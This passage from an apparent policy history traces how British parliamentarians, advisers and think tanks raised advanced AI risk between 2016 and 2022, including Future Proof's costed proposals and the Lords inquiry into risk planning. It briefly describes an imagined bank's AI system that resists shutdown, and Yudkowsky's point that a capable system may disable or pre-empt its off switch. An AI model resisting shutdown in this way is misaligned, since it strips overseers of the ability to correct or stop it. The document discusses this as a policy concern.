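Her point about Go is a strong argument against expecting a sudden surprise. If progress is steady, governments can watch it and prepare. But steady progress still passes the human level, and by her own account people ignored progress in Go until it did, so steadiness helps only if somebody is watching and has a plan. Her point about apes is weaker, because the imaginary bank's system resists a shutdown without fearing death or wanting to dominate anybody.

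Bryson was angriest about Bostrom's claim that people had taken AI safety seriously for only about five years, in a few groups at places such as Oxford and Berkeley. She called this false. Engineers had worked for decades on software that must not fail, and she had written her own doctorate, begun in the 1990s, on engineering human-like AI systems. Bostrom had evidently left out a profession that knew a good deal about the subject, although, as MPs had heard in 2016, its methods did not yet extend to systems that keep learning. A minister who wanted to fund research on control would have done well to consult both these engineers and the newer AI safety groups.

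### Lord Bird's bill

John Bird, co-founder of *The Big Issue*, a magazine sold by homeless people, introduced a Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill in the Lords with the APPG's support. He followed the example of Wales, where a 2015 Act obliges public bodies to pursue long-term wellbeing goals and created a commissioner to advise and monitor them. Bird's main interest was poverty. In an essay on the failings of the British welfare state, he argued that governments should examine every law closely for its effects on the distant future.

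On the four measures of attention, the bill was the nearest these parliamentarians came to a legal duty, though the duty would have been very general. If the law had required officials to assess the long-term effects of the AI Sector Deal before ministers agreed it, a conscientious official could have written about employment in 2050 and the energy use of data centres without mentioning AGI. Officials would have had to address AGI only if a commissioner or an MP already knew to ask about it. That person would at least have had a right to an answer, which nobody had in 2018.

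The bill did not become law. It was a private member's bill, meaning one that a backbencher introduces, and such bills rarely pass unless ministers make time for them.

### What the group achieved for its cost

*The Long View* (Cargill and John, 2021), a collection of essays on longtermism, summarises Sam Hilton's account of the APPG. According to Hilton, the group had used the equivalent of one full-time employee for one year to support the creation of Bird's bill, begin an inquiry into longtermism in policymaking, push Parliament to set up a select committee on risk, and recruit 75 parliamentarians.

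Hilton was hardly a disinterested judge, since he was the group's co-coordinator. He was also a research affiliate of CSER, which put him in the same circle as the researchers the group invited to speak. His chapter is called "A Little Bit of Funding Goes a Long Way". Longview Philanthropy, the book's publisher on the longtermist side, advises rich donors on how to protect future generations, and the book's readers were people who might fund more of the same work.

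The 75 members were about one in 20 of all MPs and peers. Joining an all-party parliamentary group (APPG) is free and doesn't oblige anyone to attend, so the figure measures goodwill more than effort. The bill failed. The claim about the select committee is the most important, because the committee had the official standing that an APPG lacks. The House of Lords appointed a committee on risk assessment and risk planning in 2020, but by then the pandemic had made poor preparation for disasters an obvious subject, and peers might well have chosen it without encouragement.

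Even if Hilton was exaggerating, the claim about value for money could still be right, because one year's salary is a tiny sum in politics. If the group raised the chance of such a committee by even a tenth, it probably got a better return than most organisations get from lobbying Parliament. However, none of the four results Hilton lists was specifically about AI. The group seems to have found it easier to recruit parliamentarians for future generations in general than for the danger discussed at its second meeting.

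### Whether ministers changed anything

No sentence in a government document clearly comes from one of these speeches. The 2021 National AI Strategy did mention non-aligned AGI, but the Office for AI produced the strategy, and no speaker in the 2018 debate had called for such a passage. Nadine Dorries, the Secretary of State, introduced the strategy to Parliament as a "step change" in the government's approach (UK Parliament, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, 2021). She began with Britain's record from Alan Turing to DeepMind.

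Clement-Jones had a good opportunity to revisit the subject in May 2022, two weeks after DeepMind announced Gato, a single AI system that could perform 604 tasks, from playing video games to captioning pictures. In the debate, recorded in Hansard as *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report)* (2022), he named Gato at the start of his speech as a sign of how fast the field was moving, but he did not ask whether it changed his committee's view of progress towards general AI. He went on to discuss data trusts, regulation, skills and autonomous weapons. Chris Holmes, who spoke next, called AI "just the latest tools" in human hands. The minister, Stephen Parkinson, began his reply by saying that the government wanted AI to deliver for people and businesses.

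The peers' persistence affected who knew about the subject more than it affected what ministers wrote. The new committee on extreme risks, whose members included Rees, Browne and Clement-Jones, met on 13 January 2021. Its witnesses that morning included Simon Beard of CSER and Stephen Cave of the Leverhulme Centre (Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning, 2021). Both men had sent evidence to Clement-Jones's AI committee in 2017. This time they did not have to fit their concerns into an inquiry about jobs and ethics, and Rees, who had said little about the danger in 2018, was among those questioning them.

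## Researchers and advocates who lobbied the government, 2019 to 2022

Between 2019 and 2022, some people who worried about advanced AI risk tried to influence the government directly. One of them became the Prime Minister's chief adviser. Two others, who had worked in government departments, founded a think tank and offered officials costed proposals.

### What Dominic Cummings wrote

Dominic Cummings, who had directed the Vote Leave campaign in the 2016 referendum, published *On the referendum #31* on his blog in March 2019. Most of this long post is about military procurement and the management of large projects such as the Manhattan Project. The last part, on AGI, explains the control problem in more detail than any peer had in the Lords debate four months earlier.

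Cummings quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American alignment researcher, on how hard it is to give an advanced system an off switch. The system must let people press the switch, without disabling it or pressing it before they do, and must keep behaving this way after rewriting its own code. Yudkowsky added that people building something smarter than themselves have to get this right on the first try.

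Cummings saw arguments both for and against developing AGI openly. In computer security, open systems tend to be safer than secret ones, because outsiders find the flaws and developers fix them. He also thought that the secretive, centralised control of nuclear weapons had avoided disaster only by luck. But trial and error works only if people survive the errors. He asked, "Are we snookered?!" He had no answer, and wondered whether alignment might prove harder than building AGI.

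Cummings's argument about politics was stronger. One analysis of the cost of AI research had suggested a government might spend up to 1% of GDP, about $200 billion, on a single experiment, because the Manhattan Project had cost roughly that share. Cummings replied that money had never been the main constraint on the Manhattan Project, so its cost didn't show how much a frightened government would pay. He used American defence budgets at the height of the Cold War instead, which put the upper bound at least five to eight times higher. He expected Washington to start spending that much if China seemed to be taking the lead.

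Cummings reported wide disagreement about when human-level AI would arrive. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had given even odds of it by 2028, while two physicists Cummings admired thought 50 to 80 years more likely. Cummings called himself "extremely non-expert" on the technology. But he was sure that the few people who took AI safety seriously had "almost zero overlap with the policy/government world", and that technical experts greatly overestimated the abilities of prime ministers.

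### What Cummings did in office

Cummings arrived in No 10 on 24 July 2019, the day Boris Johnson became Prime Minister, and left on 13 November 2020, according to his statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). Some supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people worried about advanced AI, were delighted that someone who knew the argument about AI risk held such a powerful post. The surviving evidence of his work on AI is more modest than their reaction might suggest.

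Research Professional News used freedom of information law to obtain emails concerning UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the largest public funder of British research, and reported on them in *Ex-adviser corresponded with UKRI leader Walport and successor Leyser*. In September 2019 UKRI's chief executive, Mark Walport, was invited to a roundtable on a new agency modelled on ARPA, the American body that funded early work on the internet. In May 2020 Cummings told Walport he had been rereading his "excellent note" about a deep review of AI.

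UKRI said that this review mapped its support for AI research and looked for barriers and gaps. Members of the AI Council used the evidence for their Roadmap. The review as UKRI described it was about strengthening AI research in general, and the published account doesn't mention safety. UKRI withheld much of the correspondence, so Cummings may have raised the danger in the withheld emails.

The new agency became the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with an announced budget of £800 million. It is probably Cummings's main legacy in science policy. Ministers intended it for risky research in any field, so its budget doesn't count as money for advanced AI risk, although ARIA began funding AI safety research in 2024.

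There is better evidence that concern about AI reached his team. James Phillips, one of the outsiders he brought in, was a special adviser to the Prime Minister on science and technology. In *Mind games* (The Spectator, 2023), he recalled that the team often spoke to AI researchers at technology companies. The researchers believed superintelligence was much closer than anyone was admitting in public, and some were frightened by systems they could neither understand nor control. "We grew increasingly concerned about what we heard", he wrote.

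Phillips published this account in October 2023, in an article urging the government to regulate AI, days before its AI summit. He named none of the researchers and did not say what, if anything, the team did about its concern while in No 10. The conversations probably took place much as he remembered them, but they are evidence of worry rather than policy. He later acted on the subject by co-writing *A New National Purpose* (Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues, 2023), a report for Tony Blair and William Hague.

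The pandemic is the obvious explanation for how little happened. In *Dominic Cummings*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Cummings described one day when No 10 had to deal with a possible lockdown, an American proposal to bomb targets in Iraq, and flooding. He complained that nobody in the building kept working on important matters during such crises. His examples were science and technology, productivity, and reform of the Ministry of Defence and its procurement. He did not mention AI safety at that point, though he was only giving examples.

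Cummings may have had more influence on how the government later organised its work on AI. He told Patel that in March 2020 he and others had argued for a separate body for vaccines because the normal system couldn't act quickly. Johnson freed the resulting Vaccine Taskforce from procurement rules and the usual Whitehall procedures. According to Phillips, the government modelled its £100 million AI taskforce of 2023 on that body. This shows that a method from Cummings's time in government outlasted it, but not that he persuaded ministers the danger from AI was real.

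### Boris Johnson at the United Nations

Johnson spoke about AI at the UN General Assembly on 24 September 2019, two months after Cummings arrived. He asked whether it would bring helpful robots that look after old people, or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race". The Prime Minister was joking about human extinction, and the serious passages of his speech were mostly about surveillance and freedom. He promised nothing on the control of advanced systems. MPs had been making *Terminator* references since 2016, so the timing of the speech is weak evidence that Cummings influenced it.

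On 22 September 2021, the day the government published its National AI Strategy, Johnson returned to the UN and quoted Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford who had written *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk. Johnson borrowed Ord's comparison of humanity to a teenager just old enough to get into serious trouble, but applied it to climate change, as Britain was about to host that year's climate conference.

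Cummings had been gone for ten months, so the idea must have reached the speech some other way. Ord had advised both the Prime Minister's Office and the Cabinet Office, according to his biography in *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021). This shows that he had access, but not that he discussed AI or the speech with anyone there.

### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience

Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther founded the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), originally called Alpenglow, a think tank that depended on philanthropy. Mercer had been a policy adviser in the Secretary of State's office at the Department for International Development, and Dannreuther had been a strategy consultant in the Cabinet Office. Both were also research affiliates of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge.

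*Future Proof*, which the centre published in June 2021, shows that Ord and his co-authors knew how officials work. Because a spending review, an AI strategy and a review of biological security were approaching, they proposed actions for the next 12 months, estimated the annual cost of many of them, and often named the department that should act. They rated the government's existing attention to each subject green, amber or red, and offered to arrange meetings with experts or hold workshops. An official who liked a proposal could put it straight into a budget request, whereas the Warnock-style commission that researchers had asked for in 2016 would have needed a minister to take up the whole idea first.

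The report divided the dangers of AI into three kinds. Misuse includes making fake videos for political disruption. Accidents happen when systems behave in ways nobody intended. Structural risks arise more slowly, as when AI concentrates power in a few companies or states. The report first argued that even existing AI could contribute to an extreme risk, then added that a human-level system not aligned with human values would also pose one. An official who thought AGI was unrealistic could still accept the first argument and support most of the proposals.

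The report cited a survey of hundreds of scientists whose median estimate for the arrival of human-level AI was 2040. Another survey, whose charts Cummings had posted on his blog, gave a date about 20 years later. The earlier date suited the report's call for immediate funding, though low-cost preparation would make sense with either date.

Ord and his co-authors rated the government's attention to AI amber, meaning there was some policy but not much. They praised its "laudable proactivity" in setting up the Office for AI, the CDEI and the AI Council. But they said it was spending very little on the full range of risks that AI safety researchers worried about, as distinct from bias, transparency and accountability.

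### What *Future Proof* asked for on AI

The first proposal was to track progress in AI research, at £600,000 a year, because a government that couldn't measure how fast AI was improving would always react late. Ord and his co-authors suggested a new body, perhaps inside the CDEI or the Alan Turing Institute, or a larger budget for existing monitoring. The CDEI's second AI Barometer, in 2021, did not measure AI progress, and by the end of 2022 no public unit had this job. Creating one would have been a cheap response to Joanna Bryson's point that people had ignored steady progress at Go.

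A second proposal was to spend £1.5 million a year bringing AI specialists into Parliament and the civil service. It followed the model of TechCongress, which places technical experts with members of the US Congress. It also included permanent technical posts in departments such as the Home Office, and a fund for salaries. The Treasury already paid for some officials to study economics, and Ord and his co-authors wanted similar funding for officials to study AI. The government had some general schemes for recruiting technologists, including a No 10 fellowship, but it had not created an AI equivalent of TechCongress by the end of 2022.

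The report also recommended that Britain keep AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons and carry warnings and orders, promise this publicly, and press other countries to do the same. It said Britain should not hack other countries' nuclear systems, even to gather intelligence. The argument rested on past near misses. In 1983, for instance, a Soviet officer correctly judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was false, and automation might remove that kind of doubt.

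The government came closest to meeting this request. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence promised to keep nuclear weapons under human political control however it used AI, and Britain made a similar statement with the United States and France. But this promise is weaker than the one *Future Proof* asked for, because a Prime Minister could keep sole authority to launch while relying on a warning from an AI system.

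The proposal was for the government to spend £200,000 a year testing the safety and security of computer and AI systems, from development to retirement. Friendly hackers would try to break the systems to find weaknesses that could lead to an attack or an accident. Ord and his co-authors said testers needed an incentive to point out problems, because people involved in a project tend to play them down. The sum would have paid for only a handful of specialists, far too few to test everything the armed forces used. The defence policy of 2022 promised safe and reliable AI, but that promise alone didn't make anyone responsible for finding failures.

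In 2018, the Lords AI committee proposed that the Ministry of Defence change its definition of autonomous weapons. *Future Proof* repeated the proposal and added that the definition made talks with other countries harder. By the end of 2022, the ministry had still not adopted a definition like its allies'.

The report's chapter on risk management recommended creating a Defence Software Safety Authority at £5 million a year. It would join the Defence Safety Authority's existing branches for explosives, medical services and nuclear matters. The new branch would regulate military systems that used AI and make senior officials accountable for mistakes in buying them. The government did not create it.

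The most expensive proposal was a fund of about £35 million a year to give researchers free or subsidised computing. Many advances in machine learning had needed more computing power than universities or charities could afford, so companies decided which questions to study. The fund would support work on alignment and safety, socially useful applications such as medical research, and independent checks on commercial systems. By the end of 2022 the government had not set up such a fund, but it had commissioned a review of Britain's computing needs, which reported in March 2023.

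Finally, Ord and his co-authors wanted more research on AI safety, without naming a sum. They listed four subjects:

- the alignment of very capable systems
- robustness, or how to make it behave well in situations unlike those in its training
- interpretability, or how to inspect its workings
- assurance, or how to be confident enough in it when the stakes are high

Some public money was already going to related work, including a research hub on autonomous systems at Southampton University. But the government still had no dedicated programme for alignment research at the end of 2022, though Owen Cotton-Barratt had asked MPs for such research in 2016.

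The five AI proposals with a stated cost total £42.3 million a year, most of it for computing. None would have imposed a legal duty on a company developing advanced AI. In the same report, Ord and his co-authors wanted the government to regulate machines that make DNA and to require companies to screen orders for dangerous sequences, so they did not oppose regulation in general. They may have thought that nobody yet knew what a good rule for AI developers would require. Jade Leung, one of the three contributors to the AI chapter, worked for OpenAI and sat on CLTR's board. There is no sign that this shaped the proposals, and the computing fund was partly meant to help outsiders scrutinise companies such as OpenAI.

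### How Cambridge measured its influence

CSER left the most detailed account of how these researchers thought they had changed policy. The account is *Existential Risk*, a case study of the effects of research outside academia, which the University of Cambridge submitted to the Research Excellence Framework. In this national exercise, panels grade the work of British universities, and the grades affect how much public money each university receives.

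The case study opens by claiming that CSER's research and "lobbying activity" had led governments, policymakers and AI businesses around the world to pay more attention to existential risk and introduce measures to reduce it. Its main British examples are the APPG for Future Generations and John Bird's bill, neither of which was a government measure. It also mentions workshops on propaganda and machine learning with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and advice from the APPG to civil servants at DCMS. It does not identify a decision that the department made differently as a result.

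The evidence of CSER's influence varies a good deal in strength. For the APPG and the bill, it is testimony from people who ran them. The group's coordinator wrote that it would not exist without CSER's research, and Bird said the same of his campaign and bill. Both were in a good position to know, and the coordinator's claim is very likely true because CSER researchers had helped create the group and hosted its secretariat for a year. But both were also CSER's partners. Des Browne, who testified to its influence on biosecurity, appears in *Future Proof* as a CSER visiting researcher.

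Other claims of influence have weaker evidence. The University of Cambridge credits CSER with "significant influence" on the European Commission's white paper on AI, citing a copy of the advice that CSER sent to the Commission. The copy shows that CSER gave advice, but not that the advice changed the white paper. Showing that would require comparing drafts from before and after the advice arrived, or getting an official to explain a change, which officials rarely do. The case study also lists the Lords AI committee's citation of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the 2018 report that CSER helped to write. That citation is easy to verify, but it doesn't show that the report changed the peers' minds.

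The strongest example on AI may come from the same report, which suggested that researchers should sometimes assess risks before publishing their results. In early 2019 OpenAI held back part of its work on a language model, a decision Cummings praised on his blog. The University of Cambridge presents this as a company following a CSER recommendation, but the recommendation was partly OpenAI's own, because people from OpenAI had helped write the report.

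The case study can still be honest. A university chooses its best examples, has about 750 words to describe them, and has no reason to include meetings that had no effect. It also has to explain what its own researchers contributed, although a policy usually has many causes. If five organisations ask for something that a minister already wants, all five can truthfully report that they recommended it and that it happened, so counting each report as a separate policy change would overstate their influence.

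### A small network

The same names recur throughout this work. *Future Proof* lists three lead authors and eight contributors. Ten of the eleven gave an affiliation with CSER or the Future of Humanity Institute, and for the eleventh, Leung, the report linked to a biography on the institute's website. Sam Hilton of the APPG wrote the chapter on risk management, and Haydn Belfield, CSER's contact with the APPG, wrote the one on research funding.

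People also moved between this network and government. Mercer and Dannreuther had left government, while Markus Anderljung, another contributor to the AI chapter, worked in the Cabinet Office on secondment. Leung joined the government's new AI safety body in 2023. Departments commonly get expertise this way, and in a field this small they had few other sources. Such moves can also give one group's assumptions an advantage, because an official seeking a second opinion may ask someone who trained at the same institute.

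Some of the criticism came from inside the network. *Democratising Risk* (2021), by Luke Kemp, a CSER researcher, and Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford, argued that a small and unrepresentative group had built the study of existential risk around contested values, and that a subject that concerns everyone's survival needed more democratic methods. It also criticised longtermism, which can make even a tiny reduction in extinction risk appear more valuable than relieving a great deal of suffering now. Most voters have never agreed to that trade-off. The network also had wealthy supporters, such as Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had helped found CSER, whereas few campaigns for poorer people can afford to employ former officials.

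The network's defenders can argue that its proposals are justified without longtermism. The costed AI proposals in *Future Proof*, for example, total £42.3 million a year. British officials value preventing one death at roughly £2 million when they appraise things like road safety, so the spending would be worthwhile if it saved about 21 lives a year on average. A catastrophe that killed everyone in Britain would kill about 67 million people, so the measures would only need to reduce its annual probability by about one in three million. This calculation excludes future generations and any benefit from avoiding smaller accidents. But it also assumes that the measures would reduce the risk at all. *Future Proof* gives good reasons to hope they would, but does not measure the effect.

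Another of the report's proposals depends more on contested ethics. Ord and his co-authors wanted the Treasury to stop giving benefits less weight merely because they come later. Some economists who are not longtermists agree, but the change would affect every long-term decision the Treasury makes and deserves a wider debate than a chapter on risk management can give it.

The defenders can also point to support from several parties. *Future Proof* opens with praise from, among others, the Conservatives Oliver Letwin and Pauline Neville-Jones, Browne and Toby Harris from Labour, and the Liberal Democrat MP Wera Hobhouse. This is good evidence that the network was not working for one party, but weaker evidence of intellectual breadth, because Browne and Martin Rees, who also praised the report, belonged to CSER.

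They also reply that they made their case in public, in reports and in written evidence that select committees publish, so anyone could read it and submit a rebuttal. However, CLTR also offered officials private meetings and workshops, which produce no public transcript. Britain's register of lobbyists covers consultants who approach ministers or the most senior officials for a client, so a think tank making its own case did not have to join. Companies that lobbied for themselves did not have to join either, and the largest AI developers had far more money for lobbying.

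## The House of Lords inquiry into extreme risks and the government's risk planning, 2020 to 2022

The committee that questioned Simon Beard and Stephen Cave in January 2021 was examining the list in which the government ranks the main risks to the country. A department has to prepare for each risk on the list, so adding advanced AI risk would have made one responsible for it.

### How officials ranked national risks

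The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit of the Cabinet Office, compiled the government's list of risks every two years. The full version, the National Security Risk Assessment, is classified. Its 2019 edition contained about 130 risks, according to the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). The December 2020 edition of the public version, the National Risk Register, contained 38.

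Each department first looked for risks within its own policy area and wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each one, somewhere between the most likely outcome and the worst possible one. Officials scored each scenario from one to five for its likelihood over the next two years, using historical data and modelling where they had any. They gave it a second score, also from one to five, for its impact on people, the economy, essential services and several other things. On both scales, each extra point meant a tenfold increase. Scientific advisers and ministers reviewed the results, and one department took charge of each risk.

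Advanced AI risk was at a disadvantage even before scoring, because no department was clearly responsible for it. An official writing a "reasonable" worst case would also probably have described something far less severe than human extinction.

### A worked example

A hypothetical comparison shows how a rare catastrophe scores. Suppose a likelihood score of 5 means near certainty over two years, 4 means a 1 in 10 chance, and so on down to 1 in 10,000 for a score of 1. Suppose also that an impact score of 1 means 10 deaths, 2 means 100, and so on up to 5 for 100,000 or more.

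| | Severe flood | AI system beyond human control |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in any one year | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Chance over two years | About 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Deaths in Britain if it happens | 1,000 | 67 million |
| Likelihood score | 4 | 1 |
| Impact score | 3 | 5 |
| Sum of the scores | 7 | 6 |
| Expected deaths over two years (chance multiplied by deaths) | About 100 | 6,700 |

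Officials plotted the two scores on a grid and did not have to add them. But adding them is a fair test, because each point on the scales represents a tenfold increase, so it is roughly the same as multiplying probability by damage. The flood gets the higher total, although the AI catastrophe has 67 times as many expected deaths, because the impact scale stops at 5. A disaster that kills 67 million people therefore gets the same impact score as one that kills 100,000. If the scale continued upwards, the AI catastrophe would score nearly 8 for impact, and its total would easily exceed the flood's.

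The short horizon also makes the danger look smaller. A yearly chance of 1 in 20,000 adds up to about 1 in 250 over an 80-year lifetime. Officials later lengthened the horizon from two years to five for risks without malicious intent, but that multiplies the likelihood by only two and a half, less than half a point on a scale where each point is a tenfold increase.

The example also understates the method's weakness, because it assumes that the danger is the same every year. In 2020, surveys of experts put human-level AI decades away, so even somebody very worried about it could have put the chance of catastrophe by 2022 close to zero. Officials chose risks for the assessment by their likelihood over two years, so they would have omitted this one until it was about two years away, which would be very late to start research on controlling such systems.

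Finally, nobody could know whether 1 in 20,000 was right. Officials can estimate the chance of a flood from river records, but there are no records of people losing control of an AI system more capable than themselves. If the true chance were 1 in a million over two years, the expected deaths would fall to 67, fewer than for the flood. A sceptical official could therefore defend leaving AI out, and the method could not settle the argument.

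### Whether AI was in the register

The Cabinet Office published the 2020 register on 18 December, less than four weeks before the technology hearing. Cave told the Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning that the government's assessment focused on two digital technologies, cyberattacks and disinformation, and had no separate entry for AI. The next register did not appear until 2023, so the public list also lacked a separate AI entry throughout the period.

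Cave had presumably seen only the public list. The classified assessment has two versions, marked Official-Sensitive and Secret, and either might have covered AI. The committee gained access to the less secret version in June 2021, but did not discuss the contents in its report.

### Why the Lords set up the committee

The House appointed the committee on 15 October 2020 to consider "disruptive national hazards". Britain had regarded its risk assessment as a model for other countries and had ranked a pandemic among the most serious risks for a decade, but it had prepared mainly for influenza. The government had projected up to 100 deaths from a new infectious disease. According to James Arbuthnot, the Conservative peer who chaired the committee, Covid-19 had caused 211,000 deaths by January 2023 (House of Lords, 2023), more than 2,000 times the projected maximum.

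Several of the 12 members already knew the argument about AI, including Martin Rees, Tim Clement-Jones and Des Browne, who declared his link with CSER at the technology hearing. Other members included David Willetts, the former science minister, George Robertson, a former defence secretary, and the engineer Robert Mair. The committee took evidence from 85 witnesses and received 99 written submissions.

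### The hearing on technology

None of the four witnesses on 13 January 2021 warned the peers about AGI. Only John Thornhill, innovation editor of the *Financial Times*, mentioned existential risk from AI. He said opinion ranged from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, and that this range "rather gets lost in the debate". No member asked him what the two disagreed about. Rees asked about AI "somewhat ahead", but only about whether attackers and defenders in cybersecurity would have an arms race.

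Thornhill was more concerned about nearer dangers. He had experimented with GPT-3 and expected such systems to multiply disinformation because they wrote very plausible text. He also said that AI amplifies other technologies, making their combined effects extremely hard to forecast. He suggested that science-fiction writers might imagine these combinations better than policy analysts, and the committee later took evidence from the novelist Robert Harris.

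Cave compared AI to steam. He said a committee that studied the steam engine 200 years earlier might have tried to stop boilers exploding but missed the industrialisation of warfare and the rise of communism and fascism. He criticised the assessment for mixing causes, such as cyberattacks, with outcomes, such as civil unrest. He wanted officials to start with a few outcomes they wished to avoid, then ask how AI and other factors might contribute to each. They might find, for example, that AI had made an energy grid too complex for anyone to oversee properly.

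This would have brought AI into the discussion of nearly every risk. But it would have worked less well for advanced AI risk, because the outcomes Cave named, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure or the failure of the democratic process, fall short of a permanent loss of human control, which officials would have had to add themselves. If AI were treated as a contributing factor everywhere, each department might also have left the underlying control problem to another.

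Caroline Gorski, who ran Rolls-Royce's data laboratory, came closest to the technical problem. Her company had used AI to monitor aircraft engines since about 1999 and had just published the Aletheia Framework, a method for checking such systems. She distinguished between fairness, trustworthiness and safety. A trustworthy system, in her sense, keeps behaving as its developers expect, even while it learns. Such a system could still do terrible things if its developers had designed it to, so she wanted separate questions about harm. She said that the public discussion was not yet mature enough to deal with safety and needed to "get there fast".

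Engineers check for trustworthiness in this sense by monitoring a system's inputs and comparing its outputs with what they expected. This works for a robot that inspects engine parts, because human inspectors can examine the same parts. It would be much harder with the kind of system that concerned Owen Cotton-Barratt in 2016, one whose plans nobody could evaluate. Gorski also thought that no country could deal with AI risk alone, because the technology emerges from networks spread across the world.

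Beard spent more time on the government's method than on AI. The assessment covered only the immediate future, treated risks as external events, and focused much more on attacks than on accidents or failures of whole systems. Beard said that technological risks "are not going to reach their full extent for years to come" but needed action now. Cotton-Barratt made the same argument. CSER had found the same weakness in defence purchasing, where officials assessed a new technology under current conditions and ignored how it would interact with other technologies 10 to 30 years later.

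Beard said that attackers were using AI to deceive people, who were often the weakest point in computer security. Beard also warned against assuming that experts already understood AI and only had to explain it to the public, and compared educating people about AI to teaching quantum mechanics in 1930, when physicists were still working it out.

When Willetts asked about forecasting, Beard said there was evidence that trained people could predict well about 12 months ahead, but no evidence that anyone could predict better than others beyond that. This supports the officials' reluctance to score distant risks. It is also a reason to prepare for several possible dates, since a forecast could be too late as easily as too early.

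When asked for one recommendation, Beard said engineers should treat safety as part of building AI. Beard's father built bridges and never called them "non-collapsing bridges". The comparison is a good one for professional standards, but AI developers had no equivalent of a bridge builder's load calculations.

### The written evidence from Cambridge

In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, which set out CSER's position, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues used "extreme risk" to cover both existential risks and global catastrophes from which humanity could recover. Such catastrophes might kill 10% of all people or, on a lower threshold, more than 10 million.

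They proposed asking three things about a possible disaster: which vital system it would damage, how the damage would spread across the world, and why people would fail to stop it. For the imaginary bank, the answers might be the payments system, copies of the software on other computers, and a shutdown that came too late. Officials could use these answers to find a weak point without first agreeing on how likely the disaster was.

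But Avin and colleagues did not mention AGI in their submission. They wanted Britain to take an early lead on arms control agreements for military AI, especially where it might affect nuclear weapons. They also wanted regulation, auditing and academic research that could hold developers to account, and noted that competition could push companies to release unsafe technology.

### *Preparing for Extreme Risks*

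The committee published its report on 3 December 2021. It judged the government's system "deficient", too secretive and biased against risks with low likelihood and high impact. Roger Hargreaves, who directed the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, had defended the two-year horizon, arguing that officials can describe a risk in more detail over a short period. But the committee agreed with Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, who said, "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer."

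They also noted that there were no plans for the findings of the new Office for Science and Technology Strategy, led by Vallance, to inform the risk assessment. The office was to look for important developments in emerging technology, so its officials could have noticed rapid progress in AI without those who ranked national risks taking account of it.

One alternative to the grid came from the German risk researcher Ortwin Renn, who grouped risks by nine features, including whether the damage is reversible and how long it takes to appear. His "Pandora's box" class covers risks whose likelihood and impact are uncertain but whose damage would be irreversible and wide-ranging. Advanced AI risk fits that description well. A risk in this class calls for caution, and officials don't have to invent a probability for it. Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland already used versions of the system.

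The main recommendation was an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, led by a Government Chief Risk Officer, which would audit the government's preparations and could commission research. The committee also wanted:

- a ministerial subcommittee on threats and hazards, which the government had suspended in July 2019, to meet again
- a target for spending on resilience, because the Treasury's methods favoured short-term gains
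- more training for ministers and more use of long-term forecasting methods

These proposals would have helped with advanced AI risk mainly because an independent risk officer could have commissioned a study of it without waiting for a department to volunteer. But the committee did not tell the officer to do so. All four technology witnesses had stressed the value of international work on AI risks, and the peers reported this in one sentence. Their own recommendation on international work called for a global disease surveillance system and included nothing on AI. The report has separate boxes on climate change, solar storms, biological attack, a volcanic eruption and a damaged reservoir, but none on AI.

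The committee's definition of extreme risk was also much broader than CSER's. It covered events that would cause widespread damage and prevent the government from achieving its strategic objectives, so a severe regional disaster might qualify. That made sense for a committee concerned with all national emergencies, but it put human extinction in the same category as disasters that a country can survive.

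The peers wanted general resilience, meaning the ability to absorb and recover from any kind of shock. This is sensible for power cuts, which have similar effects whatever causes them. It would also help with a limited AI accident, since a hospital that can work without computers can do so whether the cause is a storm or faulty software. But nobody recovers from an existential catastrophe, so a country can only prevent it. The peers did recommend spending on prevention where possible, and cited research which found that reducing disaster risk saves, on average, about four times what it costs. They did not consider what prevention would involve when nobody yet knew how to make advanced AI safe.

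### The consultation on a resilience strategy

The government was already planning its own reform, having promised a national resilience strategy in its Integrated Review of security and foreign policy. The Cabinet Office asked for evidence in July 2021, and Maas, Cooke and colleagues (2021) replied for CSER on 27 September with *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk*.

Maas and colleagues were pleased that the Cabinet Office treated existential risks as a separate category, but objected to how it proposed to handle them. Officials had written that it might "not be practicable for Government to plan for" existential risks that were statistically unlikely. The officials expected organisations such as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity Institute to monitor these risks and report any change in their likelihood. Maas and colleagues asked what kind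 of reports the government wanted and what it would do when it received one. These were fair questions, because officials were relying on two university centres without having agreed the arrangement with them. One of the two, the Future of Humanity Institute, closed in 2024.

Maas and colleagues also disputed the reasoning. A large asteroid strike has perhaps a 1 in a million chance of happening in a century, yet American and European space agencies plan for one. A small yearly chance can also become large over many years. Some models put the risk of nuclear war as high as 1.17% a year, which comes to about 2.3% over the two years of the government's assessment and nearly 60% over the life of a child born in 2021.

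The arithmetic is correct, but that yearly figure is at the high end of uncertain estimates, and a nuclear war would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe. There was no comparable model for AI. The examples therefore show that officials were wrong to dismiss a danger simply because it was unlikely in any one year, but they do not show how likely an AI catastrophe was. The asteroid example is the better precedent, since governments spend modest sums on the risk of an impact without expecting one soon.

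This time the Cambridge researchers named "unaligned artificial general intelligence" as an existential risk. They recommended outside audits, teams that attack systems to find their faults, rewards for reporting safety problems, and sharing information about AI accidents. They also wanted the government to measure AI progress continuously, because they considered consulting experts occasionally too slow. *Future Proof* had recommended similar monitoring in June. Maas and colleagues also suggested citizens' assemblies on which risks to reduce, which would have partly addressed the complaint that a small group was setting priorities for everyone.

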